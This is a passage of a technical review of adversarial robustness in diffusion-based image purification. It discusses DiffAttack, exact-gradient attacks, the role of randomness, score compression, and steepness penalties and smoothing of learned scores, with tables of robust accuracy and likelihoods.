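Differentiating the classifier's loss through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and gives noisy gradients, which can shrink towards zero or grow very large. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) tried to avoid these problems by attacking the intermediate images as well as the final label.

Let $x_t$ be the image at noise level $t$ while the defender adds noise, and $x'_t$ the image at the same level on the way back. DiffAttack maximises

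$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\alpha(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t,x'_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ is the classifier's loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ are weights. The second term pushes each reconstruction away from the noisy image it should resemble. Because it acts at many noise levels, part of the gradient has a shorter path to the input.

The next table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint attack, whose gradients are approximate.

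| Images and limit on the attack | No attack | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.0% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 28.1% |

Kang and colleagues argue that the attack works by making the estimated density gradient inaccurate. Their theorem concerns $q_t$ and $q'_t$, the distributions of the attacked images at level $t$ on the way up and on the way back. It bounds the total variation distance between them by

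$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s_\theta-\nabla\log q'_t\|^2+C_1}$$

plus a term that grows with the perturbation and a term for ordinary reconstruction error. If the two distributions move far apart, something on the right must be large, and Kang and colleagues take this to be the score error.

DiffAttack shows that an attacker can misdirect the purifier, but the theorem gives little support for the reading that a wrong score is the reason. The theorem compares the network with the score of the attacked reconstructions, and even a network that had learned the score of the real data perfectly would differ from that. The constant $C_1$ also includes eight times the square of the largest score the model can produce, and a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has scores of length about 55. With DiffPure's noise schedule, this constant alone can raise the bound on the total variation distance to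 about 26, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1.

### What exact gradients did to the early results

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks suited purifiers and recommended PGD with the full gradient, averaged over several random draws of the purifier's noise. Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that this lowered DiffPure's estimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) obtained 45.83% with a similar attack.

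Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy further. Their method stores only the image after each purification step and recomputes the network's internal values to compute derivatives. This gives the exact gradient, and the memory for those values does not grow with the number of purification steps. They ran 100 PGD steps on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, and then tested every attacked image with 50 fresh purifications. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.76%. On 100 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255, it was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another.

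Du and colleagues also retested DiffAttack, using its own code to produce the images. Robust accuracy was 55% with one fresh purification per image and 62% with 50, compared with the 47% Kang and colleagues reported. Counting an attack as successful the first time a random purification fails overstates its strength. An attack using exact gradients of the ordinary classification loss did better than DiffAttack, so DiffAttack's intermediate loss is not necessary for a strong attack.

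Approximate gradients can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Against the same defence, BPDA left 86% of the images correctly labelled. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes such failures to the large changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images.

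Newer purifiers report better results, though not all under the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues add more noise than DiffPure and correct the result to keep it within a ring around the original image. Their method reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reached 29.91% on CIFAR-100 and 55.90% on photographs of house numbers, against attacks that used 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws.

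### When the attacker knows the noise

Some of the remaining robust accuracy comes from randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. They compared two purifiers on CIFAR-10, one that used randomness both when adding noise to the input and when removing it, and another that used randomness only when adding noise.

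Under an ordinary attack with averaged gradients, the two purifiers had robust accuracies of 47% and 42%. These fell to 17% and 5% when the attacker knew all the random numbers. When the attacker knew only the noise added in the forward process, the first purifier kept much of its robustness and the second lost nearly all of it. If this noise protected images mainly by masking the perturbation, both purifiers should have stayed robust in the last test, because the noise was still being added.

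This fits the earlier calculation for denoisers, in which a perturbation much smaller than the noise in each pixel was still large compared with the noise along the perturbation's own direction. For DiffPure, a perturbation of 8/255 in every coordinate is about ten standard deviations of the noise along that direction.

Liu and Wei measured how randomness misleads the attacker. Perturbations that they built for two different sets of random numbers had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. When they averaged gradients over many draws of the random numbers, the resulting perturbation still had a similarity of only 0.17 to the best attack on one particular draw. Fixing the random numbers lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% to 23.7%. This drop overstates the effect of randomness because the 71.9% comes from an attack that does not average its gradients, and averaging alone reduced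 accuracy to 59.3%.

An attacker normally cannot know fresh random numbers in advance, so 23.7% is not the accuracy of a deployed purifier. But it is a better measure of the score's quality, because hidden randomness can protect an image even if the score is poor. Hidden randomness also gives less protection when the attacker can resubmit an image. If a purifier handles an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) report in *DiffBreak* that the defence collapses when an evaluation accounts for both randomness and resubmission.

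### How the score compresses perturbations

The remaining 23.7% needs a different explanation. Purification moved attacked images further from their clean originals. The average L2 distance, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and structural similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Liu and Wei therefore reject the intuitive explanation that the score pulls an attacked image back to its original.

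These distances do not show that the score is inaccurate. After 100 noising steps, a CIFAR-10 image lies about 9.4 from its original on the same scale, so denoising with the score removes most of that distance. Denoising cannot recover details that the noise has erased, so even a perfect sampler would replace them with other plausible details.

With the random numbers fixed, Liu and Wei found that purification draws neighbouring inputs together. Images scattered at a distance of about 1.0 around a clean image ended up only 0.24 from their common centre. The purifier pulls them towards its own version of the clean image, which depends on the random numbers. The more it compressed the neighbourhood, the more attacks it withstood:

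| Noising steps | Share of a small random change that remains | Robust accuracy with fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

If a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 0.23 of its size, the classifier receives one of less than 2/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier could withstand on its own and used this to predict the purifier's robustness. For 100 noising steps, they predicted 26% to 28%, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version that runs only the reverse steps, without adding noise, they predicted 41% to 45%, but the measured value was 34.9%. The predictions use random perturbations, but an attacker can search for directions that shrink less.

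The compression comes from the score. In a single reverse step, a small random change is multiplied by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha_t}{D}\,\nabla\cdot s_\theta\right),$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise that the matching forward step adds. The factor is below 1 where the divergence of the score is sufficiently negative, that is, where the score arrows converge. The forward process itself shrinks changes by no more than about a tenth. Compression is therefore not a rival to the idea that the score pulls inputs back towards the data. It is the same pull, directed at a plausible image instead of the original one.

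As in the example with points in the plane, the score compresses changes that lead away from the data and largely preserves changes along the data. If a purifier erased some directions completely and left the others untouched, a surviving share of 0.23 would correspond to about 5% of the directions, or 160 out of 3,072, being left untouched. A perturbation confined to those directions would pass through at full size. The score may not distinguish such a perturbation from a legitimate difference between two images, and a wrong label would then be the classifier's error.

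Kassis and colleagues instead argue from theory that gradient attacks mainly act on the diffusion model and steer its outputs towards an adversarial distribution. That would make the score network the weak part. Both accounts predict wrong labels, so measuring robust accuracy cannot distinguish them. A direct test would compare the network's reverse path with the path under the exact score, but the exact score is unknown for photographs.

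### Denoisers that misjudge the noise

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look at the denoiser's error more directly. They consider a purifier that removes all the noise in one step. If the true noise is $\epsilon$ and the network predicts $\epsilon_\theta$, the output is

$$\hat{x}=x+\sigma(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta),$$

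where $\sigma$ is the noise level relative to the image. The output is the clean image plus a scaled copy of the network's mistake. At $\sigma=0.5$, an error of 0.1 in every coordinate of the predicted noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by 2.8. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with the noise level, both in pixels and by a measure of perceptual difference.

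Some of this error is unavoidable. For standard Gaussian data and noise with $\sigma=0.5$, the best possible denoiser still has a root-mean-square error of 0.45 per coordinate, because several clean values could have produced the same noisy one. The measured distances therefore reflect both the network's errors and the information lost to noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues then use a PGD-like search to find noise vectors whose denoised images confuse the classifier, and train the classifier on those images. This makes the classifier more tolerant of the errors but leaves the score network unchanged.

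### False zeros of the score

Yoon and colleagues' method moves an image until the learned score is close to zero. The true score is zero at every peak of the density, but also at the bottom of a valley and at saddle points, which are peaks in some directions and valleys in others. A learned score can also be zero at other points, only because of the network's errors.

Suppose the true score is $-x$, with a single peak at zero, and the network outputs $-x+0.5\sin(20x)$. An input that starts at 0.5 and follows this output stops at 0.42, where nothing in the data should hold it. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, treat such false zeros as a failure of purification. Instead of following the score until it vanishes, they look for a nearby image that the network reconstructs well after many different small doses of noise. They minimise the expected reconstruction error

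$$R_\theta(x;\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left\|\hat{x}_\xi-x\right\|^2,$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\hat{x}_\xi$ is the image that the network recovers in one step from $x+\sigma\xi$. Writing $\hat{x}_\xi$ in terms of the score and integrating by parts gives

$$R_\theta(x;\sigma)=D+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\|s_\theta\|^2+2\,\nabla\cdot s_\theta\right],$$

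with the score evaluated at the noisy points $x+\sigma\xi$. The first term in the bracket favours points where the score is small. The second favours points where the score arrows converge, as they do at a peak. For the two clusters at $-5$ and $+5$, the score is zero both at the midpoint and at each centre. With very little noise, the bracket is 48 at the midpoint and $-2$ at a centre, so the new measure correctly prefers the centre.

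The measure still depends on the learned score, so errors in that score can distort it. In the sine-wave example, the bracket at very low noise is about $-13$ at the false zero and $+18$ at the true peak. At $\sigma=0.3$, the average covers several waves, so the ripple cancels out and the minimum returns to zero. PurSAMERE therefore starts with heavy noise and works down through 232 levels to $\sigma=0.01$.

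At the lowest levels the average covers too small an area to remove such ripples, so PurSAMERE uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each level it moves a short way in the direction that raises the reconstruction error most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original point. This favours broad regions of low error over narrow dips. Hoang and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, minimising $R_\theta$ leads to a peak of the network's own log-density as the noise vanishes. The theorem does not guarantee that the data distribution also has a peak there.

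On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, PurSAMERE correctly labelled 85.68% of clean images and 69.08% of attacked ones, even though the attacker knew its random numbers. Liu and colleagues' best purifier had reached 39.16% on attacked images in a comparable setting. Some of the gain may come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues also trained on purified images.

The attack was also weak because it used BPDA, an approximation under which DiffPure's robust accuracy was 86%, compared with 42% under exact gradients. Du and colleagues found a similar gap for another purifier that, like PurSAMERE, takes many gradient steps on a learned function. That purifier takes 1,500 noisy steps along the gradient of a learned log-density, and its robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA but 6.1% under exact gradients. Until someone attacks PurSAMERE with exact gradients, 69% is only an upper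 limit on its robust accuracy and weak evidence that the method avoids false zeros.

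## Making the score locally averaging by penalising its steepness

A purifier can try to avoid errors in the learned score, but the errors stay in the network. Yeats and colleagues try to prevent them by changing the network's training. In the workshop paper that contains their random-path argument, they conjecture that a score close to its own local average is harder to attack, and they penalise the network's steepness to bring the score closer to that average.

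### The local averaging conjecture

Let $M$ be a learned score, and consider a ball of small radius $\varepsilon$ around each point $x$. One way to measure how far $M$ is from local averaging is

$$LV(M)=\sup_x\left\|M(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon}\,M(x')\right\| .$$

The expectation is a plain mean over the ball, and the supremum is the largest gap between the score at a point and the mean around it. A score with $LV(M)=0$ is exactly locally averaging.

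The conjecture is that if two models fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $LV$ should have fewer log-likelihood adversaries and change less when the training sample changes. Reducing a model's $LV$ should also change its score mostly where data are sparse, so the adversaries should disappear faster than the fit worsens.

Averaging over a ball should give a steadier estimate because it draws on more data. In one dimension, the mean score over an interval is the difference in log-density between its ends, divided by its length. In the earlier sample from two clusters, the empirical score at the midpoint was 140 instead of zero. The empirical log-density is about 10 higher at $1$ than at $-1$, so the mean score between them is about 5, and averaging reduces the error by a factor of about 28.

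Yeats and colleagues also considered making the score small everywhere, which would remove adversaries by flattening the density, but the model would then no longer describe the data. They argue that local averaging should do less harm because an inaccurate score incurs a large training loss where data are plentiful. They expect the training loss to influence the score more than the averaging penalty does in dense regions, and less in sparse ones.

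### From averages to steepness

A function is harmonic if its value at the centre of every ball equals its mean over that ball. Of all functions with given values on the edge of a region, the harmonic one has the least energy, a measure of how much a function varies inside the region. In one dimension, it is the straight line between the two end values. If the data determine the score on both sides of a gap, minimising the energy would fill the gap with a straight line, which is exactly locally averaging.

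The energy in question is the Dirichlet energy, which Yeats and colleagues define for a map $\phi$ as

$$\mathcal{E}[\phi]=\tfrac12\int\|d\phi_x\|^2\,dx .$$

Here $d\phi_x$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The double bars denote its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the map stretches a very small change at $x$. The training loss is the denoising loss plus $D\gamma\,\|ds_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $D$ is the number of input coordinates and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

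For a CIFAR-10 image the Jacobian has more than nine million entries. Power iteration finds its spectral norm without computing them all:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of $v\cdot s_\theta(x)$ with respect to $x$ by backpropagation, and scale it to length 1. Call the result $u$.
3. Move the input a short way along $u$ and against it, and divide the difference between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. This is the new $v$.
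4. Return to the first scaling step with the new $v$. After five rounds, take the length of $v$ as the estimate.

Each round amplifies the steepest direction more than the others. If it is twice as steep as the next steepest, its component grows fourfold relative to that one per round, or about a thousandfold in five rounds. When several directions are almost equally steep, the search may not settle on one, but it still estimates the maximum slope well. Apart from finite-difference error, the estimate cannot exceed the true maximum.

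### What the penalty does to a Gaussian

The effect is easiest to calculate for one-dimensional Gaussian data with variance $\sigma^2$. The true score is $-x/\sigma^2$. If the network outputs $-ax$, the penalised loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left(-ax+\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)^2+\gamma a^2=\sigma^2\left(a-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^2+\gamma a^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

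$$a=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\gamma} .$$

The network therefore learns the score of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2+\gamma$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the steepness falls from 100 to 50.

The general theorem concerns data near a thin set, with Gaussian noise of equal variance in each of $D_\perp$ off-manifold directions. Each direction contributes its own fitting error, but the spectral norm counts their shared slope only once. Minimising $D_\perp\sigma^2(a-1/\sigma^2)^2+D\gamma a^2$ gives a learned off-manifold variance of

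$$\sigma^2+\frac{D}{D_\perp}\gamma .$$

The theorem assumes that the set is nearly flat at this scale and that the score is steeper across it than along it. If the off-manifold directions have unequal variances, the penalty first widens the distribution along the narrowest one. Pope and colleagues found that the worst perturbation of a Gaussian at its mean is in this same direction.

Two experiments by Yeats and colleagues agree with the formula. In the first, they trained diffusion models on an eight-dimensional standard Gaussian and compared the learned distributions with Gaussians of different widths. Over 20 trials, the closest match had a variance of about $1+\gamma$. In the second, they trained score networks around a single point in 16 dimensions with $\sigma=0.1$, and the networks' slopes corresponded to a variance of $\sigma^2+\gamma$.

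Adding extra noise with variance $\gamma$ to the data would have produced the same slopes, since it also turns $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma^2+\gamma$. According to *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021), Kingma and LeCun showed in 2010 that score matching on noisy data is approximately score matching on clean data plus a regularisation term. Noise widens the data in all directions and puts training points further out, whereas the spectral penalty widens only the steepest directions and adds no points.

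### Measuring dimension with an attack

The added variance depends on $D_\perp$, so the slope of a penalised score shows how many dimensions the data occupy locally, which Yeats and colleagues call the topological dimension. In three-dimensional space, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the slope is 50 around an isolated point, 40 around a line and 25 around a plane.

To measure the slope one has to leave the data in an off-manifold direction, and an attack finds such a direction without being told where it is. The attacker starts at a data point $x$ and takes ten PGD steps against the score, moving at most $\sigma$ in total, to reach a less probable point $\tilde x$. The slope and the estimated dimension are then

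$$\delta=\frac{\|s_\theta(\tilde x)-s_\theta(x)\|}{\|\tilde x-x\|},\qquad \hat d=D-\frac{D\gamma}{\delta^{-1}-\sigma^2} .$$

For the line, $\delta^{-1}=0.025$, so $\hat d=3-0.03/0.015=1$.

The experiments used artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. Swirl is a spiral curve, LineDiskBall joins pieces of one, two and three dimensions, and HyperTwinPeaks is a curved surface of any chosen dimension. The older estimators, MLE and MiND, infer the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. The table gives the root mean squared error of each estimate, measured in dimensions, over five trials.

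| Data (true dimension) | MLE, 10 neighbours | MLE, 20 | MiND, 10 | MiND, 20 | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirl (1) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Swirl with noise (1) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| LineDiskBall (1–3) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| HyperTwinPeaks (10) | 2.44 | 2.24 | 3.71 | 5.07 | 0.29 |
| HyperTwinPeaks (30) | 9.49 | 9.48 | 20.05 | 20.91 | 0.40 |

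On the 30-dimensional surface, the new estimate was typically off by 0.4 and the older ones by 9 to 21. The older methods did well on the simple datasets. MiND with 20 neighbours was the most accurate on the clean spiral, and three of the four older settings beat the penalised score on LineDiskBall, one of them narrowly. The best number of neighbours varied by dataset, the weakness Yeats and colleagues set out to avoid. Their method requires a network that fits the data very well and has reached the minimum described by the theorem.

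These requirements would be very strict for images. Suppose images had a local dimension of 72 in a space of 3,072, again with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$. Measuring the slope 1% too low would give an estimated dimension of about 130, and measuring it 1% too high would give about 12.

The dimension of the data can be estimated from a score without the penalty or the attack. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that at low noise the score points towards the data, so score vectors from around a point span the off-manifold directions. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dimension from the ordinary denoising loss. Near a thin set, a good network can predict almost all the noise in off-manifold directions but almost none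 of the noise along the data. The squared error is therefore about 1 for each dimension of the data manifold, and the total is approximately the manifold's dimension.

With a transformer network at $\sigma=0.05$, this method's error averaged 3.2 dimensions over five artificial manifolds, compared with 7.1 for the best of the older estimators that use only distances and shapes among neighbouring points. On four of the five manifolds, at least one of these older estimators was more accurate than the denoising loss at its best setting, but none did well on all five.

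### Likelihoods under attack on CIFAR-10

The evidence on robustness comes from three diffusion models that Yeats and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with different penalties. The attacks lower the likelihood that the models assign to real photographs, which Arvinte and colleagues did not test. The table gives bits per dimension under attacks with L2 limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Clean | Random change, 0.2 | One PGD step, 0.2 | Random change, 0.8 | 20 PGD steps, 0.8 |
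|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.288 | 3.810 | 4.182 | 4.834 | 5.282 |
| 0.0001 | 3.387 | 3.776 | 4.127 | 4.803 | 5.211 |
| 0.0002 | 3.464 | 3.793 | 4.118 | 4.787 | 5.187 |

The strongest penalty improved the result under the strongest attack by 0.095 but worsened the result on clean images by 0.176. The penalised model would have the better average only if more than about 65% of its inputs were under that attack.

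Random noise alone produces most of the rise seen under attack. In the model without a penalty, random noise of length 0.8 raised the value by 1.546, which is 78% of the 1.994 rise under PGD. Choosing the direction adversarially added 0.448 without the penalty and 0.400 with the strongest penalty. Much of the rise under random noise may be correct, so a smaller rise is not necessarily an improvement.

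The clean averages come from 2,560 test images and the attacked ones from 100. All three models were tested on the same images, so comparisons between models within a column are more reliable than comparisons between the clean and attacked columns. Yeats and colleagues report no error bars for the table. If the penalty's effect had a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per dimension across images, the improvement of 0.095 would have a standard error of 0.03 over 100 images.

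Computing time limited both the number of images and the strength of the attack. The attackers differentiated through the ODE solver and produced about six attacked images per GPU-hour. They tried the adjoint method to save memory, but found the resulting equation too hard to solve. Their attack took 20 PGD steps, while Arvinte and colleagues needed about 400 before their attack near real images levelled off. A longer attack could widen or close the gap between the models.

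The same table gives stronger support to Yeats and colleagues' observation that diffusion models seem more robust than normalizing flows even without the penalty. GLOW's average rose from 3.4 to 6.3 under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most one brightness level. The ordinary diffusion model reached only 5.3 under an L2 limit of 0.8, which allows all of those changes and many larger ones. The comparison still depends on whether 20 steps were enough to find the diffusion model's weak points.

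### A flat score and a locally averaging score

The score of a Gaussian is linear, so its value at any point equals its mean over any ball centred there, whatever the variance. Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 therefore both have $LV=0$, but moving 0.1 from the mean lowers the log-density by 0.005 nats in the first and 50 nats in the second. This shows that local averaging and low steepness are different properties. In the experiments on Gaussian data, the score the network had to learn was already exactly locally averaging, and the penalty changed only its steepness.

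A small $LV$ doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For example, a Gaussian model with twice the correct standard deviation is also exactly locally averaging, but its log-density falls away from the mean by only a quarter of the correct amount.

The best argument for penalising steepness is that it also makes the score locally averaging in a gap between data. Yeats and colleagues state on their conference poster that lowering a score's Dirichlet energy brings it closer to local averaging. This is correct if the data fix the score on both sides of the gap, because the least steep path across is a straight line, and each point on a straight line is the average of the points equally far on either side.

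The line can still be wrong. Between the clusters at $-5$ and $+5$, the true score is about $-3$ at $x=-2$ and $+3$ at $x=2$. A straight line between these values has a slope of 1.5, while the true slope at the midpoint is 24. Integrating the line makes the log-density at the midpoint 3 nats lower than at $x=2$, when it should be 7.3 nats lower, so the midpoint density is 74 times too high relative to the density at $x=2$. This may be much better than what an unconstrained network would produce, but the error is now systematic instead of random.

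Penalising steepness also pushes the score somewhat towards averaging outside gaps. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) shows that a penalty on the Jacobian at noisy inputs approximately equals a penalty at the clean inputs plus a penalty on the second derivatives. A function whose second derivatives are all zero is linear, and therefore locally averaging. But the second term is proportional to the noise variance, so at $\sigma=0.01$ it is multiplied by 0.0001. The approximation also uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries.

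Yeats and colleagues report likelihoods, learned variances and dimensions, but no values of $LV$. Their experiments therefore test the penalty but not the conjecture.

### One steep direction can hide the rest

The classical link between harmonic maps and Dirichlet energy also uses the Frobenius norm, which takes into account the steepness in every direction. Yeats and colleagues use the spectral norm, which measures steepness only in the steepest direction, so a map can minimise their energy without being harmonic.

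For instance, suppose the score has a slope of $-10{,}000$ across the data and a ripple along the data whose slope reaches 10. The spectral norm is 10,000 with or without the ripple, so the penalty does not discourage the ripple. Yet in the earlier example, ripples this steep let an attacker change the log-likelihood by thousands of nats.

The spectral norm does have the advantage of limiting how much the score can respond to the worst small change, which is the change an attacker looks for. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) relates training on attacked inputs to penalties of this kind, and shows that an attack on the network's local linear approximation becomes power iteration in the limit of large steps. The spectral norm also bounds the Frobenius norm, which can be at most $\sqrt D$ times as large, but for CIFAR-10 that factor is about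 55, so the bound is loose enough to allow many ripples.

Measuring dimension also depends on the choice of norm. A squared Frobenius penalty of strength $c$ would penalise the slope in each off-manifold direction separately, so the learned variance would be $\sigma^2+c$ however many such directions there were, and the slope would not reveal the dimension. The spectral norm makes the measurement possible, but the argument from harmonic functions does not hold with it.

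### Where the penalty acts

The Dirichlet energy gives every unit of volume the same weight, but training evaluates the penalty only at noisy training points. The penalty and the score error therefore have the same weight, the density $p$. In one dimension, training minimises

$$\int p(x)\left[(m(x)-s(x))^2+\gamma\,m'(x)^2\right]dx$$

over the learned score $m$, where $s$ is the true score. Because $p'/p=s$, the minimiser satisfies

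$$m=s+\gamma\,(m''+s\,m') .$$

The density itself has dropped out of the condition, so the penalty has no greater effect where data are scarce. If the penalty had the same weight everywhere, the condition would be $m=s+(\gamma/p)\,m''$. Where $p$ is tiny, the last term would force $m''$ towards zero and make the score locally averaging, as the conjecture requires.

The actual penalty acts on steep places, and the steepest may be next to the data, so the score will not always change mostly in sparse regions. With $\gamma=0.001$, the penalty lowers the slope between the two clusters from 24 to about 23.3 (3%) and changes the slope at the cluster centres by 0.1%. For data on a line with noise of $\sigma=0.01$, it lowers the off-manifold steepness from 10,000 to 909 (91%), right where the training points are densest.

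These calculations assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the penalty has no direct effect on a region that no noisy training point reaches. At low noise, few samples fall far from the data, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes, so the penalty is mostly absent where it is most needed.

A penalty that makes the network smoother near the data could plausibly also make it smoother in the gaps, because the network shares its weights between regions. Nothing in the theory contradicts this. High noise levels also put training points in the gaps, although the score there is already fairly flat at those levels. Evaluating the penalty at points chosen from the gaps would be a more direct remedy. The two-cluster example suggests that this would produce the straight line, which is stable but has a systematic error.

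### What a flatter score does to the denoiser

A penalty that makes the likelihood less sensitive can make the denoiser more sensitive. By Tweedie's formula, an off-manifold input at distance $x$ from the data becomes $x+\sigma^2 s(x)$ after denoising. If the data have no width of their own in that direction, the true score is $-x/\sigma^2$ and the denoiser removes the displacement completely. With the penalised score, a share of

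$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\gamma}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2+\gamma}$$

remains. When $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, half of any off-manifold perturbation survives.

If the loss has the same weight at every noise level and nearly all directions are off-manifold, the strongest penalty in the CIFAR-10 table would leave 2% of a perturbation after denoising at $\sigma=0.1$ and two thirds at $\sigma=0.01$. A purifier built on such a network would remove attacks less well in its last steps. The penalised models' denoised images have not been tested under attack, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

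### Steepness penalties since 2023

Later work has taken up the dimension estimates more than the conjecture. In his dissertation, *Advancing Regularization Methods for Interpretable and Robust Deep Learning*, Yeats (2024) places the study in the part on interpretability and lists its contributions as the added variance and the measurement of dimension. The part on robustness deals with classifiers.

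Others have penalised the steepness of diffusion models to improve the images they generate. In *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker–Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models*, Niemann, Martínez Muñoz and Suárez Gonzalez (2026) penalised the Frobenius norm of the score's Jacobian, which is the norm the harmonic argument requires, though they too evaluated it at noisy training points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average FID over 20 training runs fell from 20.3 to 17.0, but the standard deviations between runs were 11.4 and 7.5, so the difference is only about one standard error. Training with the penalty took three times as long.

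The penalty had its strongest effect at low noise, as the added-variance formula predicts. The score lost fine detail there, and the denoising loss rose. A penalty on the size of the score, which Yeats and colleagues had warned against, lowered the FID to 17.5 with almost no extra computation. This makes it doubtful that flatness itself caused the gain. Niemann and colleagues did not test any attacks.

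Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three latent models trained on ImageNet and found that the models with better samples had steeper denoisers in their most responsive directions. This is a reason to be selective about which slopes to reduce. Images differ along these directions, so a small change in the noisy input should produce a different image. The denoiser's slope equals one plus $\sigma^2$ times the score's slope, so the score is usually not steep in the directions where the denoiser is. A spectral penalty on the score mostly affects the off-manifold directions, where a good denoiser is nearly flat.

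The next experiments changed the steepness during training. A mild penalty on the denoiser's response to random changes lowered a small model's FID from 59.8 to 56.1, but a penalty ten times as strong made the FID worse than with no penalty. Increasing the response in the useful directions lowered the FID to 54.4, and combining this with the mild penalty lowered it to 52.4. In a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the model with the increased response put fewer samples in the gaps between clusters. A straight line across such a gap would put more samples there, because it makes the density in the gap too high.

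## Smoothing the score and what it costs

A steepness penalty only indirectly brings a score closer to its local average. A more direct method is to replace the score at each point with its average over a neighbourhood. Researchers have studied this mainly to learn why diffusion models generate new images instead of copying their training data. They use "smoothing" for four different operations.

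### Four operations with one name

Adding noise to the data smooths the density. If $k$ is the density of the noise, the noisy data have density $\int k(x-y)\,p(y)\,dy$. Because $\nabla p = p\,s$, their score is

$$\frac{\int k(x-y)\,p(y)\,s(y)\,dy}{\int k(x-y)\,p(y)\,dy}.$$

This is an average of the clean scores around $x$, in which each score counts in proportion to the density at its location.

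Averaging the score itself leaves the density out:

$$\bar s(x)=\int k(x-y)\,s(y)\,dy .$$

If $k$ is uniform over a ball, this is the plain mean in the local averaging conjecture. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (Yao and Paulin, 2026) uses the fact that $\bar s$ is the gradient of the averaged log-density. Langevin dynamics that follows $\bar s$ at one fixed noise level therefore converges to a density proportional to the geometric mean of the nearby densities, whereas adding noise produces their arithmetic mean. If the density is 1 in half of a neighbourhood and one millionth in the other half, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.001. Adding noise thus puts much more probability into the empty space beside the data than smoothing the score does.

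Another operation changes the formula for the empirical score. For training points $x_i$ and noise level $\sigma$, that score is

$$\frac{c(x)-x}{\sigma^2},\qquad c(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2T\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $T=1$. At low noise, the nearest training point has almost all the weight. Raising the temperature $T$ softens the weights, so that points further away also count.

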